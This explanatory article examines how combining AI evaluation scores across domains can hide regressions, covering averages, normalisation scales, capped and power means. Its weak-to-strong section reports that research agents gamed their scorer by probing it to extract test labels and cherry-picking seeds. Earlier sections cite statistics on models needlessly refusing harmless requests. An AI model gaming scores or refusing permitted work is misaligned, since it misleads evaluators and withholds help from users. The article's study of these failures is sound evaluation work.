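# Scoring AI Systems Across Many Domains So That Gains in One Cannot Hide Losses in Another

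## The problem, the vocabulary and a worked example

Developers who change an AI model, whether by training it further, giving it new standing instructions or merging it with another model, usually want to know if the change made it better overall. They test the model in several areas, such as honesty, mathematics and the handling of dangerous requests, and combine the results into one score. Leaderboards rank models by such scores, and automated searches use them to choose among candidate models. But a model can improve in one area, get worse in another and still get a higher combined score, so a reader who sees only that score cannot tell that anything got worse.

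A *domain* is an area of behaviour or data that has its own score. An *aggregation rule* is a function that turns a list of domain scores into one number, one ranking or one accept-or-reject verdict. Aggregation rules differ mainly in which trade-offs between domains they allow.

### The model that refuses everything

The simplest example needs only one domain. A harmlessness test typically consists of dangerous requests, and the model earns credit each time it declines one. A model that declines every request, dangerous or not, therefore gets full marks. In *Constitutional AI*, an Anthropic paper on training a model from a short list of written principles, Bai, Kadavath and colleagues (2022) noted that an assistant that answered "I don't know" to everything would be harmless but useless. Their earlier assistant had a milder form of this problem. It often refused controversial questions,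 and after one objectionable query it could stay evasive for the rest of the conversation. They attributed this to the crowdworkers who rated its answers, who had rewarded evasive responses to harmful inputs. For the later paper, they told raters to prefer the less evasive of two equally harmless replies.

*XSTest* (Röttger, Kirk and colleagues, 2023) measures how often models refuse safe requests, using 250 safe prompts that look dangerous, such as a question about how to kill time at an airport. A model that complies with everything would score perfectly on these prompts, the opposite flaw to that of a harmlessness test, so *XSTest* also includes 200 unsafe prompts that differ from the safe ones by small edits ("kill a person" in place of "kill a Python process"). Meta's Llama 2, running with its original standing instructions, fully refused 38% of the safe prompts and partly refused another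 21.6%. Without those instructions, full refusals fell to 14%. A small Mistral model refused almost none of the safe prompts, but it complied with more of the unsafe ones than any other model tested. Adding a safety instruction made it safer but raised its full refusals of safe prompts from 0.8% to 9.6%.

The evidence is mixed on whether a model that refuses more dangerous requests must also refuse more harmless ones. *SSP-Bench* (2026) reports a strong rank correlation across models (0.836, where 1 is perfect agreement) between safety scores and refusals of harmless borderline questions. *The Refusal–Compliance Tradeoff* (2026), an audit of 21 models, found practically no relation between needless refusals and compliance with harmful requests. One model in that audit, Airavata, refused about 41% of harmless requests and still complied with about 12% of harmful ones. Both results compare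 different models, so neither settles what happens when a developer changes a single model. Röttger and colleagues came closer to testing that when they added and removed instructions. GPT-4 refused all but one of their unsafe prompts and answered nearly all the safe ones, so the tradeoff is at least avoidable. A scorer cannot infer one refusal rate from the other and has to measure both.

### Losses that nobody intended

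Some of these losses could be deliberate. A team with a harmlessness target can game the test by training its model to refuse more, knowing that the test contains no harmless requests. A team that chooses not to game the test can still end up with losses through selection. When it tries many methods and keeps the one with the highest average, it also keeps any losses that the average hides.

If 100 methods each shift five domain scores at random and independently, with a mean of zero and a standard deviation of 5 points, the one with the largest average gain will raise the average by about 5.6 points. About half the time, at least one of its five scores will have fallen.

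A real case comes from model merging, which combines several fine-tuned copies of one base model ("experts") by adding a weighted mix of their parameter changes to the base. *SLIM* (Jeong, Suzuki and Matsuo, 2026) looked for the mix with the highest unweighted mean of five domain scores. It measured each of eight experts alone and each equal-weight pair, 36 models in all, then fitted a quadratic function to the 36 averages and chose the mix with the highest predicted average. On Llama-3.1-8B, this was about 70% of one instruction-following expert and 30% of a safety expert. On tests not used to choose the mix, it scored as follows.

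| Domain | Base model | Chosen merge |
|---|---|---|
| Instruction following | 0.3 | 33.8 |
| Mathematics | 21.4 | 36.8 |
| Coding | 37.8 | 58.5 |
| Multilingual translation | 47.5 | 32.1 |
| Safety | 5.6 | 75.2 |
| Average | 22.5 | 47.3 |

The average more than doubled while translation lost about a third of its score. The loss came from one of the merged models, the instruction-following expert, which scored only 22.1 in translation when tested alone. A slower evolutionary search, limited to 200 evaluations, found merges that kept translation at 48.6, but their average on the same tests was 45.5, so anyone choosing by the average would reject them. On a second base model, Gemma-2-9B, the identical procedure improved all five domains. Whether the rule does damage depends on which candidates are in the pool, and the person running the search does not know that beforehand.

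The safety tests in this experiment contained only harmful prompts, so refusing harmless ones did not lower a model's score. This is a mild form of the problem with the refusing model. Jeong and colleagues checked for it and found that their Llama merge refused 16.3% of harmless prompts, the highest average rate among the eleven methods they compared. When they replaced the safety score with one that also counted needless refusals, the merge fell from first place to second.

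### The running example

The following scores are invented. A developer makes three modified versions, A, B and C, of a model called Base. Each score runs from 0 to 100, and higher is better.

| Domain | Base | A | B | C |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Honesty | 60 | 95 | 66 | 98 |
| Refusing harmful requests | 50 | 90 | 58 | 99 |
| Answering harmless requests | 90 | 60 | 90 | 10 |
| Resisting flattery | 70 | 70 | 75 | 70 |
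| Following instructions | 80 | 80 | 81 | 80 |
| **Plain average** | **70** | **79** | **74** | **71.4** |

A improves a lot in two domains and gets much worse in one. B improves a little in four domains and gets worse in none. C refuses nine in ten harmless requests, so it is close to the model that refuses everything.

The *baseline* is the reference model against which a change is measured. Here it is Base, the model before the change. A fall below the baseline is a *regression*. If the developer set out to improve honesty and the refusal of harmful requests, those two are the *target domains*. The other three are *guard domains*, which the change must not harm. The plain average weights both kinds equally, since it adds the five scores and divides by five.

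By that average A wins, B comes second, and C beats Base.

C gets its result through *compensation*, where a gain in one domain makes up for a loss in another. The term comes from multi-criteria decision theory, the study of choices that have to serve several goals. *A Coherence-Based Measure of AGI* (2025) draws on that field to distinguish compensatory rules from non-compensatory ones, under which a poor result in any critical domain limits the overall result. A rule can also allow partial compensation.

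Some scoring rules let gains in one domain cancel losses in another. The *exchange rate* is the number of points gained in one domain that cancel one point lost in another. Under the plain average, it is one for one, whatever the starting scores. Compared with Base, C gains 38 points in honesty and 49 in refusing harmful requests, a total of 87, and loses 80 in answering harmless requests. The net gain of 7 points, divided among five domains, gives C its lead of 1.4. C's average would not fall to Base's until C answered only 3% of harmless requests.

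Unequal weights change how large a gain must be to offset a loss in another domain, but a large enough gain still offsets it. If a rule gives domain $i$ the weight $w_i$, a gain of $w_j/w_i$ points in domain $i$ cancels a loss of one point in domain $j$. Doubling the weight of a guard domain therefore doubles the gain a developer needs elsewhere to offset a loss there. *Human-Centred, Risk-Constrained Evaluation of Financial Document Recognition* (Lonkar, 2026) considers software that reads invoices and bank statements, where a single dropped minus sign may be a critical error. It states the general result that any weighted arithmetic score can rank one system above another even though the first is worse on a critical dimension. Lonkar would let a composite score rank systems but not decide which of them are acceptable.

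Adding scores also assumes that a point means the same thing in each domain. *When benchmark inferences do not compose* (2026) distinguishes this question, *commensurability*, from compensability. Two tests may both be scored from zero to one, but a gain of 0.05 may not be the same amount of improvement on each. Even with a perfect common scale, evaluators would still have to decide whether a gain in one domain can make up for a failure in another. In the paper's example of legal research, a high quantitative score does not make up for a citation that nobody can trace.

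*Level-based* rules use only the new model's scores, while *change-based* rules compare them with the baseline. In the table, Base scores 60 for honesty and A scores 60 for answering harmless requests. A level-based rule that treats all domains alike has to treat these two scores alike, but a change-based rule counts A's 60 as a fall of 30 points. The choice doesn't affect the ranking under the plain average, because the average of the changes (9 for A, 4 for B and 1.4 for C) equals the change in the average. The choice matters a good deal when a rule treats losses differently from gains.

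Change-based rules need a baseline, though, and whether a model gained or lost can depend on which one is chosen. The Llama merge scored 15.4 points lower in translation than its base model, but 10 points higher than the expert that supplies most of the mix.

### Equal weights in current practice

Plain averaging over domains is still a common way to report results. *AlphaEval* (Lu, Xu and colleagues, 2026) tested commercial AI agents on 94 tasks that seven companies supplied from their own business. The tasks fall into six occupational domains, and the overall score is the unweighted mean of the six domain scores. *RePolicy* (2026), which studies software that detects unsafe behaviour by AI agents, averages over six benchmarks in the same way. Each benchmark counts for one sixth of the score, although the smallest has 289 examples and the largest has 2,653.

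There is a sensible reason for this. Alrashed and Orabona (2025), in *Mix, MinHash, and Match*, a paper on training data for Arabic, Turkish and Hindi, first average the tests inside each category and then average the categories:

$$s = \frac{1}{|C|}\sum_{c \in C}\left(\frac{1}{|T_c|}\sum_{t \in T_c} s_t\right)$$

Here $C$ is the set of categories, $T_c$ the set of tests in category $c$, and $s_t$ the score on test $t$. Averaging twice keeps a category from dominating the result just because people wrote more tests for it, but a gain in one category can still compensate for a loss in another. The double average also gives each test in a smaller category more weight, which few readers will notice. AlphaEval has 11 tasks in human resources and 23 in procurement, so a point on one human-resources task moves the overall score about twice as far as a point on one procurement task.

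Lu and colleagues think no single aggregate score captures readiness for production, because results varied so much between domains. The best agent scored 64.41 out of 100 overall, but domain results ranged from 62.0 in technology research down to 30.0 in human resources.

Others keep a critical domain out of the average. *HearsayBench* (Iranmanesh, Lotfi and colleagues, 2026) tested the advice that models give to people whose legal or social position closes off the usual options, such as stateless people who risk detention if they go to the police. Its composite score leaves out harm, which is reported separately because the harm scores do not track the composite. GPT-6.1-Sol had the highest composite of the 15 models, 4.39 out of 5, yet six of the others gave advice less likely to bring punishment from the user's family, employer or community. Leaving harm out prevents fluent answers from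 offsetting unsafe advice in the composite, but readers must still check the harm scores separately and decide how to act on them.

### What a good rule should do

A good rule should reject C, because hardly anyone wants an assistant that refuses 90% of harmless requests, however honest it is. A rule that ranks C above Base has failed at its main purpose.

A is harder to judge. A public information service might gladly give up 30 points of helpfulness for A's honesty, but a company selling a general assistant might lose its customers over it. No formula can settle that, so the people who write the scoring rule should deliberately choose an exchange rate or a limit, and write it down before they see the scores. A plain average applies a one-for-one exchange rate by default, without anyone having to justify it.

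The rule also has to tolerate noise. Suppose a model's true rate of answering harmless requests is 90%. On a test of 250 prompts, the size of the safe half of XSTest, chance typically moves its score by about 2 points. If a rule rejected every model that scored lower than before in any of five domains, an unchanged model retested on fresh questions would fail about 31 times in 32, assuming that each score is as likely to fall as to rise. Noise can also change rankings. In the merging experiment on Gemma, the two best pairs of experts averaged 65.34 and 65.19, and when Jeong and colleagues redrew the test questions at random 1,000 times, the winner changed in 40.9% of the draws. But a rule that allows 2-point drops because they are probably noise will also allow real ones. If each update becomes the baseline for the next, ten updates that each lose 2 points in the same guard domain will lose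 20 points in total.

Finally, the rule should reward progress. A developer can avoid every regression by never changing the model, and a rule that only penalizes losses would score Base as highly as B. B is better than Base in four domains and worse in none, so the rule should score B higher.

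## Putting different domains on one scale

A plain average lets a one-point gain in one domain offset a one-point loss in another only if it uses raw scores. Evaluators often convert each domain's result to another scale first, usually because the domains have different units or very different starting scores. The conversion changes how large a gain in one domain must be to offset a loss in another, even before evaluators apply an aggregation rule. In the running example, conversion can lift C above B or drop C far below Base.

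### Four scales and their exchange rates

Let $b$ be the baseline's score in a domain and $x$ the new model's score, both out of 100. The *raw change* is $x - b$. *Relative change* divides the raw change by the baseline score, and *headroom closed* divides it by the distance from the baseline to a perfect score:

$$\text{relative change} = \frac{x-b}{b} \qquad\qquad \text{headroom closed} = \frac{x-b}{100-b}$$

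Evaluators of game-playing systems use a fourth scale, which compares the system with a human. If $h$ is the human's score and $r$ is the score of a player that picks its moves at random, then

$$\text{human-normalised score} = \frac{x-r}{h-r}$$

This scale is level-based because it does not use the baseline model's score. The gap between two models' scaled scores still equals the difference between their raw scores divided by $h-r$.

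Each scale divides the raw change in domain $i$ by some number $D_i$, which is 1 for raw points. If a rule then takes the plain average of the scaled changes, a gain of $D_i/D_j$ points in domain $i$ cancels a loss of one point in domain $j$. The divisors act as weights, although nobody chose them to reflect how much each domain matters.

Base scored 50 for refusing harmful requests and 90 for answering harmless ones. The last column below shows how many points a model must gain in refusing harmful requests to offset one point lost in answering harmless ones.

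| Scale | A | B | C | Points needed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Mean raw change | +9 | +4 | +1.4 | 1 |
| Mean relative change | +21.0% | +6.9% | +14.5% | 0.56 |
| Mean headroom closed | −26.5% | +10.5% | −121% | 5 |

C scores higher than B on relative change. Its fall from 90 to 10 counts as −89%, and even a fall to zero would count as only −100%, while it gains 63% in honesty and 98% in refusing harmful requests. Headroom closed limits gains instead of losses. A domain can contribute at most +100%, but C's fall counts as −800%. Perfect scores in the other four domains would add up to +400%, so no improvement elsewhere could make up for the fall.

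Headroom closed also puts A below Base, which leaves B as the only model that improved. This seemingly cautious result depends on the damaged domain having started high. If Base had answered only 30% of harmless requests, C's fall to 10% would equal just 29% of the headroom, and C would beat Base with a mean of +33%. A loss of a given size counts for more under headroom closed when the baseline is strong, and the reverse is true of relative change.

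The merged Llama model in the previous section gained 15.4 points in mathematics and lost 15.4 in translation, so the two changes cancel in raw points. They add up to a net gain when measured as relative changes (+72% and −32%), but to a net loss when measured as headroom closed (+20% and −29%). Evaluators can avoid choosing a scale by ranking the models within each domain, but ranks discard the size of every gain and loss.

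### Relative change in multi-task learning

Multi-task learning trains one network to do several tasks, such as outlining the objects in a photograph and estimating the angles of their surfaces. Researchers measure the first by a percentage of overlap and the second by an error in degrees, so they cannot sensibly average the raw results. Maninis, Radosavovic and Kokkinos (2019), in *Attentive Single-Tasking of Multiple Tasks*, introduced a measure that many later papers adopted:

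$$\Delta_m = \frac{1}{T}\sum_{i=1}^{T}(-1)^{l_i}\,\frac{M_{m,i}-M_{b,i}}{M_{b,i}}$$

Here $T$ is the number of tasks, $M_{m,i}$ is the result of the multi-task method $m$ on task $i$, and $M_{b,i}$ is the result of a network trained on that task alone. The exponent $l_i$ is 1 for measures where lower is better and 0 otherwise, so a drop in error counts as a gain. $\Delta_m$ is the mean relative change from the single-task baselines.

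In one of their experiments, a single network learned five image tasks. Compared with five separate networks, it scored 2.9% lower on detecting edges, 7.3% lower on outlining objects, 5.3% lower on outlining body parts and 3.2% lower on finding the most noticeable object. Its error in estimating surface angles rose 14.4%, from 14.90 to 17.04. The mean loss is 6.62%, and estimating surface angles, the only task measured by its error, accounts for 43% of it.

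The formula counts gains as positive, so this result is −6.62%. Maninis and colleagues called the quantity an average drop and listed it in their tables as 6.62, with an arrow to show that lower is better.

Both conventions have been in use ever since. *MultiTab* (Sinodinos, Wei and Armanfard, 2025) and *Frequency Switching Mechanism for Parameter-Efficient Multi-Task Learning* (2026) report gains as positive. *Delve into the Applicability of Advanced Optimizers for Multi-Task Learning* (Zhou, Cao and colleagues, 2026) treats $\Delta_m$ as a drop, so its best results are negative. *MOON* (Zhou, Lyu and colleagues, 2026) also describes it as a drop to minimise, but its printed formula makes gains positive. *EMAN* (2026) uses a similar signed average but compares each method with a basic multi-task network, so a positive result there does not mean that the method beat separate networks. Anyone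 comparing figures across these papers has to check both the sign and the baseline.

The optimizer study also shows how unstable the measure can be. On CityScapes, a dataset of street scenes, one method had an average drop of 7.29% over three random starts, with a spread of ±4.61. Another method, run without the usual smoothing of its training updates, had an average drop of 120.78%. Accuracy cannot fall by more than 100%, so at least one error measure must have more than doubled.

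### Low scores and weak baselines

Relative change inflates gains when the baseline score is close to zero. The Llama merge raised instruction following from 0.3 to 33.8, an increase of about 11,000%, and its mean relative change over the five domains is about 2,500%. If translation had fallen to zero, the mean would still be about 2,490%, so it would do practically nothing to reveal the loss. Rounding also matters, because a baseline reported as 0.3 could be anywhere between 0.25 and 0.35, and the mean varies by more than 700 percentage points over that range.

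Comparing a method with a weak model when stronger ones exist can also inflate its score. In *TabPFN-MT*, Cureton and Armanfard (2026) built a model that predicts several columns of a table at once, and computed $\Delta_m$ against a simple neural network trained separately for each column. On datasets with several columns to predict, the new model had an average F1 score, which penalizes both missed cases and false alarms, of 0.421. That was about 6% better than the simple network (0.398) and 59% better than XGBoost, a popular method based on decision trees (0.265), but 2.5% worse than a random forest, an older tree-based method (0.432). The new model beat all three on plain accuracy. Cureton and Armanfard report all these scores and acknowledge that the best single-task models sometimes lead on F1, but a reader who saw only the comparison with the simple network would not know that.

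The result also depends on the size of the single-task networks used as the baseline. Maninis and colleagues tested a small shared network with changes designed to stop tasks from interfering, and it came within 0.11% of separate networks of the same size. Compared with their largest separate networks, the same scores are a drop of about 6.1%. The first comparison isolates the effect of making tasks share a network, while the second matters to someone who could run the larger networks instead. They used same-size baselines in their tables and the largest network as the reference in their charts of performance against computation.

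A new method's gain over a baseline can disappear when the baseline is given the same improvements. *End-to-End Multi-Task Learning with Attention* (2018) reported percentage gains over an ordinary single-task network. But in its simplest test, with only two classes of object, a single-task network with the paper's own attention mechanism (a component that selects useful features) beat every multi-task method.

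### Accuracy or error

Evaluators can report the same result as 90% accuracy or a 10% error rate. This choice doesn't affect the size of a change in raw points, since a 30-point drop in accuracy is a 30-point rise in error, but it does affect the size of a relative change. When A's rate of answering harmless requests fell from 90% to 60%, its accuracy dropped by a third but its error rate quadrupled, from 10% to 40%.

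Headroom closed is just relative change computed on errors. If $e_b = 100 - b$ is the baseline's error and $e_x = 100 - x$ is the new model's error, then

$$\frac{e_b-e_x}{e_b}=\frac{(100-b)-(100-x)}{100-b}=\frac{x-b}{100-b}$$

The sign factor in $\Delta_m$ makes a fall in error count as a gain, but switching from accuracy to error still changes the divisor. The verdicts in the running example can therefore reverse even though the models' behaviour stays the same. A developer who reports mean relative change in accuracy would rank A first and C second, while one who reports mean relative change in error would find both worse than Base.

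The same reversal appears in published results. Sinodinos and colleagues compared their model, MultiTab-Net, with single-task models, including FT-Transformer, on eight prediction tasks from simulated particle collisions. Higher scores were better on every task, and the maximum was 100. The table gives the published $\Delta_m$ and the result of applying the same formula to each score's distance from 100.

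| Model | Published, from scores | Recomputed from errors | From errors, without task HLP5 |
|---|---|---|---|
| MultiTab-Net | +1.2% | −17.7% | +1.5% |
| FT-Transformer | −3.4% | +2.1% | −9.6% |

One task, HLP5, causes the whole reversal. The baseline already explained 99.19% of the variation in that quantity, leaving an error of 0.81. MultiTab-Net scored 97.96, only 1.2% lower, but its error was two and a half times as large. FT-Transformer scored 99.87, cutting the baseline's error by 84%. This gain outweighed its losses on five of the other seven tasks.

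Neither version is correct for every purpose. If each error does the same harm and the model runs many times a day, an error rate that rises from 0.81% to 2.04% means two and a half times the harm, and reporting a change of 1.2% badly understates that. If the task is only one of eight rough indicators of general ability, it makes little sense to let it decide the result. Evaluators should choose between the versions before they see the results, as with any exchange rate.

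Dividing by a small headroom also magnifies noise. In the previous section, chance alone moved the measured score on a 250-prompt test by about 2 points when the true score was 90. Those 2 points are about 2% of the score but 20% of the headroom, enough to shift the five-domain mean of headroom closed by 4 percentage points. The baseline's score is also noisy, and it determines the divisor. If Base happened to score 92 instead of 90, A's loss in that domain would grow from 300% to 400% of the headroom.

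### Performance gap recovered

A scale with two fixed reference points avoids the choice between accuracy and error. Burns and colleagues introduced one in *Weak-to-Strong Generalization* (2023), a study of whether a strong model can learn well from a weaker one. Their experiments stand in for a future in which people have to supervise AI systems more capable than themselves. As *Selective Weak-to-Strong Generalization* (2025) describes the procedure, it needs three models. Researchers train a small model on correct labels, then train a large model on the small model's labels, mistakes included. They also train a copy of the large model on correct labels, as the ceiling. The *performance gap recovered*, or PGR, is

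$$\text{PGR}=\frac{\text{weak-to-strong}-\text{weak}}{\text{strong ceiling}-\text{weak}}$$

A PGR of 0 means the large model did no better than its weak teacher, and 1 means it did as well as if it had learned from correct labels. *Discrepancies are Virtue* (2025) writes the formula with errors instead of accuracies, which gives the same result because it reverses the sign of both the numerator and the denominator.

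But PGR divides by the gap between the weak model and the ceiling, so in an average over several domains, a point of accuracy counts most where that gap is smallest. *Improving Weak-to-Strong Generalization with Reliability-Aware Alignment* (2024) includes a pairing of Mistral-7B as the weak model and Llama3-8B as the student. The gap was 3 points on a test of general knowledge and 1 point on school mathematics, so one point of accuracy added 0.33 to PGR on the first test and 1.0 on the second. On two other tests in that pairing, the weak model beat the ceiling, which made the divisor negative. An improvement over the weak model would then have lowered PGR, and the paper treats the measure as invalid there.

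A small gap between the weak model's score and the ceiling also makes PGR noisy. *How to Mitigate Overfitting in Weak-to-strong Generalization?* (2025) used a 500-question mathematics test on which the weak model scored 11.4% and the ceiling was 19.6%. One more correct answer raises PGR by 0.024. On a test of that length, chance typically moves a score near 20% by about 1.8 points, which changes PGR by about 0.22. The paper repeated the evaluation on 5,000 questions and found results consistent enough to keep using the shorter test.

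In Anthropic's 2026 study *Automated Weak-to-Strong Researcher*, Wen, Qiu and colleagues gave nine agents based on Claude Opus 4.6 the job of raising PGR. The agents proposed training methods, tested them and shared their findings. The researchers picked the weak and strong models partly because the gap between them was large. Two of the researchers had spent seven days tuning four earlier methods and reached a PGR of 0.23 on a test of predicting which chatbot replies people prefer. The agents reached 0.97 on this test within five days, after 800 combined hours of work that cost about $18,000.

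The results in other domains were less even. According to Anthropic's *Automated Alignment Researchers* (2026), a summary of the study, the best method reached 0.94 in mathematics but 0.47 in coding. The second-best reached 0.75 in mathematics and made coding performance worse. Averaged over all three domains, the best method would score 0.79, which hides the fact that it recovered less than half the gap in coding. When Wen and colleagues tried one of the leading methods on Claude Sonnet 4 with Anthropic's production training system, they measured a gain of 0.5 points, within the noise. A high PGR on small models was therefore weak evidence that the method would be useful in production.

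The agents also cheated. They could submit predictions and receive a PGR score as often as they liked, so they changed their answer to one test question at a time and learned the correct label from whether the score rose. They also tried many random seeds and kept the one that happened to score highest. In mathematics, one agent noticed that the most common answer to a problem was usually right and ignored the weak teacher. Anthropic detected and disqualified such entries. Rescaling does not prevent the label trick, because any score that rises with each correct answer reveals the same information.

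### Human-normalised scores and caps

For years, reinforcement learning researchers tested their agents, which learn by trial and error, on 57 Atari video games with unrelated scoring systems. In *Skiing*, a random player scores about −17,098, the human reference player about −4,337, and a perfect player −3,272. Relative change divides by the baseline score, so an improvement on a negative baseline would come out negative. The human-normalised score avoids this by dividing the agent's gain over the random player by the human's gain over the random player.

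Scoring games relative to human level does not give them equal influence on the average. A perfect *Skiing* score is only 108% of human level, while MuZero, a DeepMind agent, reached 27,469% in *Beam Rider*. An agent with that *Beam Rider* result and zero in the other 56 games would average 482%, nearly five times the average of an agent that matched the human in every game.

Badia, Piot and colleagues (2020), in *Agent57*, therefore also reported a capped score, which counts any result above human level as 100% and any result below the random player as zero:

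$$\text{capped score}=\max\{\min\{\text{human-normalised score},\,1\},\,0\}$$

Their own agent, Agent57, was the first to beat the human reference in all 57 games. The table compares it with its predecessor, Never Give Up, and with MuZero.

| Agent | Games above human level | Mean | Capped mean |
|---|---|---|---|
| MuZero | 51 | 5,662% | 89.9% |
| Never Give Up | 51 | 3,422% | 95.1% |
| Agent57 | 57 | 4,766% | 100% |

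MuZero has the highest ordinary mean but the lowest capped mean. The capped mean also separates MuZero from Never Give Up, though both beat the human in the same number of games. In the six games where each fell short, MuZero averaged about 4% of human level and Never Give Up about 53%. MuZero's very high *Beam Rider* score cannot make up for that difference, because each game's score is capped at 100%.

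*Generalized Data Distribution Iteration* (2022) objects that a capped score of 100% shows that an agent passed human level but not by how much, so further progress does not raise the score. The human reference may also be too easy to beat. *A Review for Deep Reinforcement Learning in Atari* (2021) describes an alternative called SABER, which uses human world records as the reference and sets the cap at twice the record.

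Capping also reduces noise, because variation above the limit no longer affects the result. *Deep Reinforcement Learning at the Edge of the Statistical Precipice* (2021) uses an *optimality gap*, the average shortfall below a chosen threshold, and found that it gave narrower confidence intervals than the mean. Discarding the top and bottom quarters of the results and averaging the rest also controls outliers, but *Performance Asymmetry in Model-Based Reinforcement Learning* (2025) found that the same games fall in those quarters in run after run. The trimmed average therefore ignores an agent's most persistent failures as well as its biggest successes, whereas a cap removes only the part of a score above the limit.

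Suppose the developer in the running example decides that 90 is good enough in every domain and counts nothing above it. C loses 8 points of credit in honesty and 9 in refusing harmful requests, and its average falls from 71.4 to 68, below Base's 70. A averages 78 and B stays at 74. The cap correctly ranks C below Base, but by only 2 points. Below 90, a point gained in one domain still offsets a point lost in another, so C would have beaten Base again if it had answered 21% of harmless requests instead of 10%.

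## Arithmetic, geometric and harmonic means

Unlike a capped average, the geometric and harmonic means make a point worth more in a domain where the model scores low. Together with the plain average, they belong to a family called the *power means*:

$$M_p=\left(\frac{1}{n}\sum_{i=1}^{n}s_i^{\,p}\right)^{1/p}$$

Here $s_i$ is the score in domain $i$, $n$ is the number of domains, and $p$ is an exponent that the evaluator chooses. With $p=1$ the formula gives the arithmetic mean, or plain average. With $p=-1$ it gives the harmonic mean, which is $n$ divided by the sum of the reciprocals $1/s_i$. The formula is undefined at $p=0$, but as $p$ approaches zero the result approaches the geometric mean, the $n$th root of the product of the scores. As $p$ falls towards minus infinity, the result approaches the lowest score. A lower exponent gives a lower result unless all the scores are equal.

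### Exchange rates that move with the scores

A small gain in domain $i$ raises the power mean at the rate

$$\frac{\partial M_p}{\partial s_i}=\frac{1}{n}\left(\frac{M_p}{s_i}\right)^{1-p}$$

The exchange rate is the rate for domain $j$ divided by the rate for domain $i$, so a gain of $(s_i/s_j)^{1-p}$ points in domain $i$ cancels a one-point loss in domain $j$. Suppose a model scores 90 in one domain and 30 in another.

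| Mean | Gain needed at 90 to cancel one point lost at 30 | Gain needed at 30 to cancel one point lost at 90 |
|---|---|---|
| Arithmetic | 1 | 1 |
| Geometric | 3 | 0.33 |
| Harmonic | 9 | 0.11 |

So the harmonic mean drops sharply when the weak domain's score falls, but very little when the strong domain's score does. People usually adopt it for the first effect and overlook the second.

These rates hold only for small changes. As a domain's score falls, each further point lost there lowers the overall score more, which is why model C is marked down in the running example.

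| Mean | Base | A | B | C |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Arithmetic | 70 | 79 | 74 | 71.4 |
| Geometric | 68.5 | 77.9 | 73.1 | 55.8 |
| Harmonic | 67.1 | 76.8 | 72.3 | 34.0 |

The geometric and harmonic means both put C far below Base. Even a small change in the exponent is enough, since C falls behind Base once $p$ is below about 0.85. But the protection is weaker than the table suggests. C would overtake Base again if it answered 28% of harmless requests under the geometric mean, or 37% under the harmonic mean, so an assistant that refuses nearly two thirds of harmless requests could still count as an improvement.

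A still beats B under all three means, although A lost 30 points in answering harmless requests and B lost nothing anywhere. That domain started at 90, and a point lost from a high score lowers the geometric and harmonic means less than a point lost from a low one. At Base's scores, a gain of 0.31 points in refusing harmful requests cancels one point lost in answering harmless ones under the harmonic mean. Under the geometric mean, the gain must be 0.56 points, the same as under relative change in the previous section, because a small change in the geometric mean is proportional to the average relative change. The two methods differ only when a score falls a long way, because other domains can make up for a fall to zero under relative change but not under the geometric mean.

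No other exponent would put B first. Sorted from lowest to highest, A's scores are 60, 70, 80, 90 and 95, and B's are 58, 66, 75, 81 and 90. Because A's score is higher at every position, any level-based rule that treats the domains alike and gives more credit for higher scores will rank A first. A rule that ranks B first would have to use Base's scores or distinguish guard domains from the others.

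Stricter means are also more sensitive to noise in a weak domain. On a test of 250 harmless prompts, chance typically moves C's score of 10 by about 1.9 points. That shifts C's arithmetic mean by 0.4 points, its geometric mean by about 2 and its harmonic mean by more than 4.

### What to do with a zero

A single zero makes the geometric mean zero, and the harmonic mean approaches zero as any one score does. Under either mean, a model that scores zero in one domain therefore gets the same overall score as a model that scores zero in all of them. Evaluators usually avoid this by replacing zeros with a small positive number, called a floor, though the choice of floor can affect the results more than the choice of mean.

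*A Definition of AGI* (Hendrycks, Song and colleagues, 2025) defines artificial general intelligence (AGI) as matching the versatility and proficiency of a well-educated adult. To measure progress towards AGI, the paper splits cognition into ten domains, each worth a tenth of the total score, and adapts tests from human psychology for each. OpenAI's GPT-4 scored 27% and its successor GPT-5 scored 57%, though both scored zero in long-term memory storage, the ability to keep learning new information.

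Reynolds (2025), in *From Checklists to Clusters*, objected that under equal weights a system could earn 9 points for speed even if it retained nothing between sessions. Hendrycks and colleagues had conceded much of this. They warned that a system that scored 90% overall but had no memory storage would have a kind of amnesia, and they recommended publishing the ten scores alongside the total.

Fares Fourati, in *A Coherence-Based Measure of AGI*, proposed changing the total itself. The measure avoids picking a single exponent by averaging the power mean over all exponents from −1 to 1:

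$$\text{AGI}_{\text{AUC}}=\frac{1}{2}\int_{-1}^{1}M_p\,dp$$

The subscript stands for "area under the curve", where the curve is $M_p$ plotted against $p$. Fourati replaces any score below $10^{-6}$ (on a scale where 1 is full marks) with $10^{-6}$. The published results are in percent and use a slightly earlier set of scores, in which GPT-5 totalled 58.

| Model | Arithmetic | Geometric | Harmonic | Area measure |
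|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4 | 27 | 0 | 0 | 7 |
| GPT-5 | 58 | 16 | 0 | 24 |

Fourati describes the floor as small enough to leave the domain scores unaffected. That is true of every score except zero, but the zeros largely determine the result. With the current domain scores, GPT-5's geometric mean is 15% with a floor of $10^{-6}$ and 39% with a floor of 1%. GPT-4, which has four zeros, goes from 0.2% to 9%. GPT-5 therefore scores about 66 times as high as GPT-4 with the first floor and about 4 times as high with the second. Averaging over exponents doesn't remove the problem, since a 1% floor raises GPT-5's area measure from 24% to about 36%.

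Neither floor is obviously right. A floor of 1% is arguably closer to what such tests can detect, but nobody has measured that.

The floor also weakens Fourati's evidence for the measure. GPT-5's 24% is close, and much closer than 58%, to the 10% and 18% that two versions of the model scored on ARC-AGI-2, a set of hard visual puzzles. With a 1% floor, the area measure would be twice the higher of those scores. The closeness could also be accidental, since the percentages come from unrelated scales.

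How evaluators divide the domains matters just as much. Hendrycks and colleagues score memory storage (0% for GPT-5) separately from memory retrieval (40%). Averaging the two into one memory domain would give GPT-5 20% there, and its geometric mean over the resulting nine domains would rise to 54% without any change in its abilities. Splitting domains has the opposite effect. GPT-5's 70% for on-the-spot reasoning includes a zero for adapting to unstated rules, and when Fourati took a weighted geometric mean of the subtests, the domain score fell to 19%.

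A zero may also reflect a problem with the test more than a weakness in the model. *A Definition of AGI* takes its tests from human psychology, and *Definitional alignment before capability alignment* (2026) points out that validating such tests on people does not establish that they measure the same property in machines. One invalid test out of ten can shift an arithmetic mean by at most 10 points, but a zero on that test makes the geometric mean zero, whatever the other scores are.

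Anyone optimising such a score would start with the domains where the system scores zero. If GPT-5 went from 0% to 1% in memory storage, its geometric mean, calculated with the tiny floor, would rise by 23 points. Going from 1% to 30% would add another 16 points, although most users would probably notice only this second improvement.

### The Human Development Index

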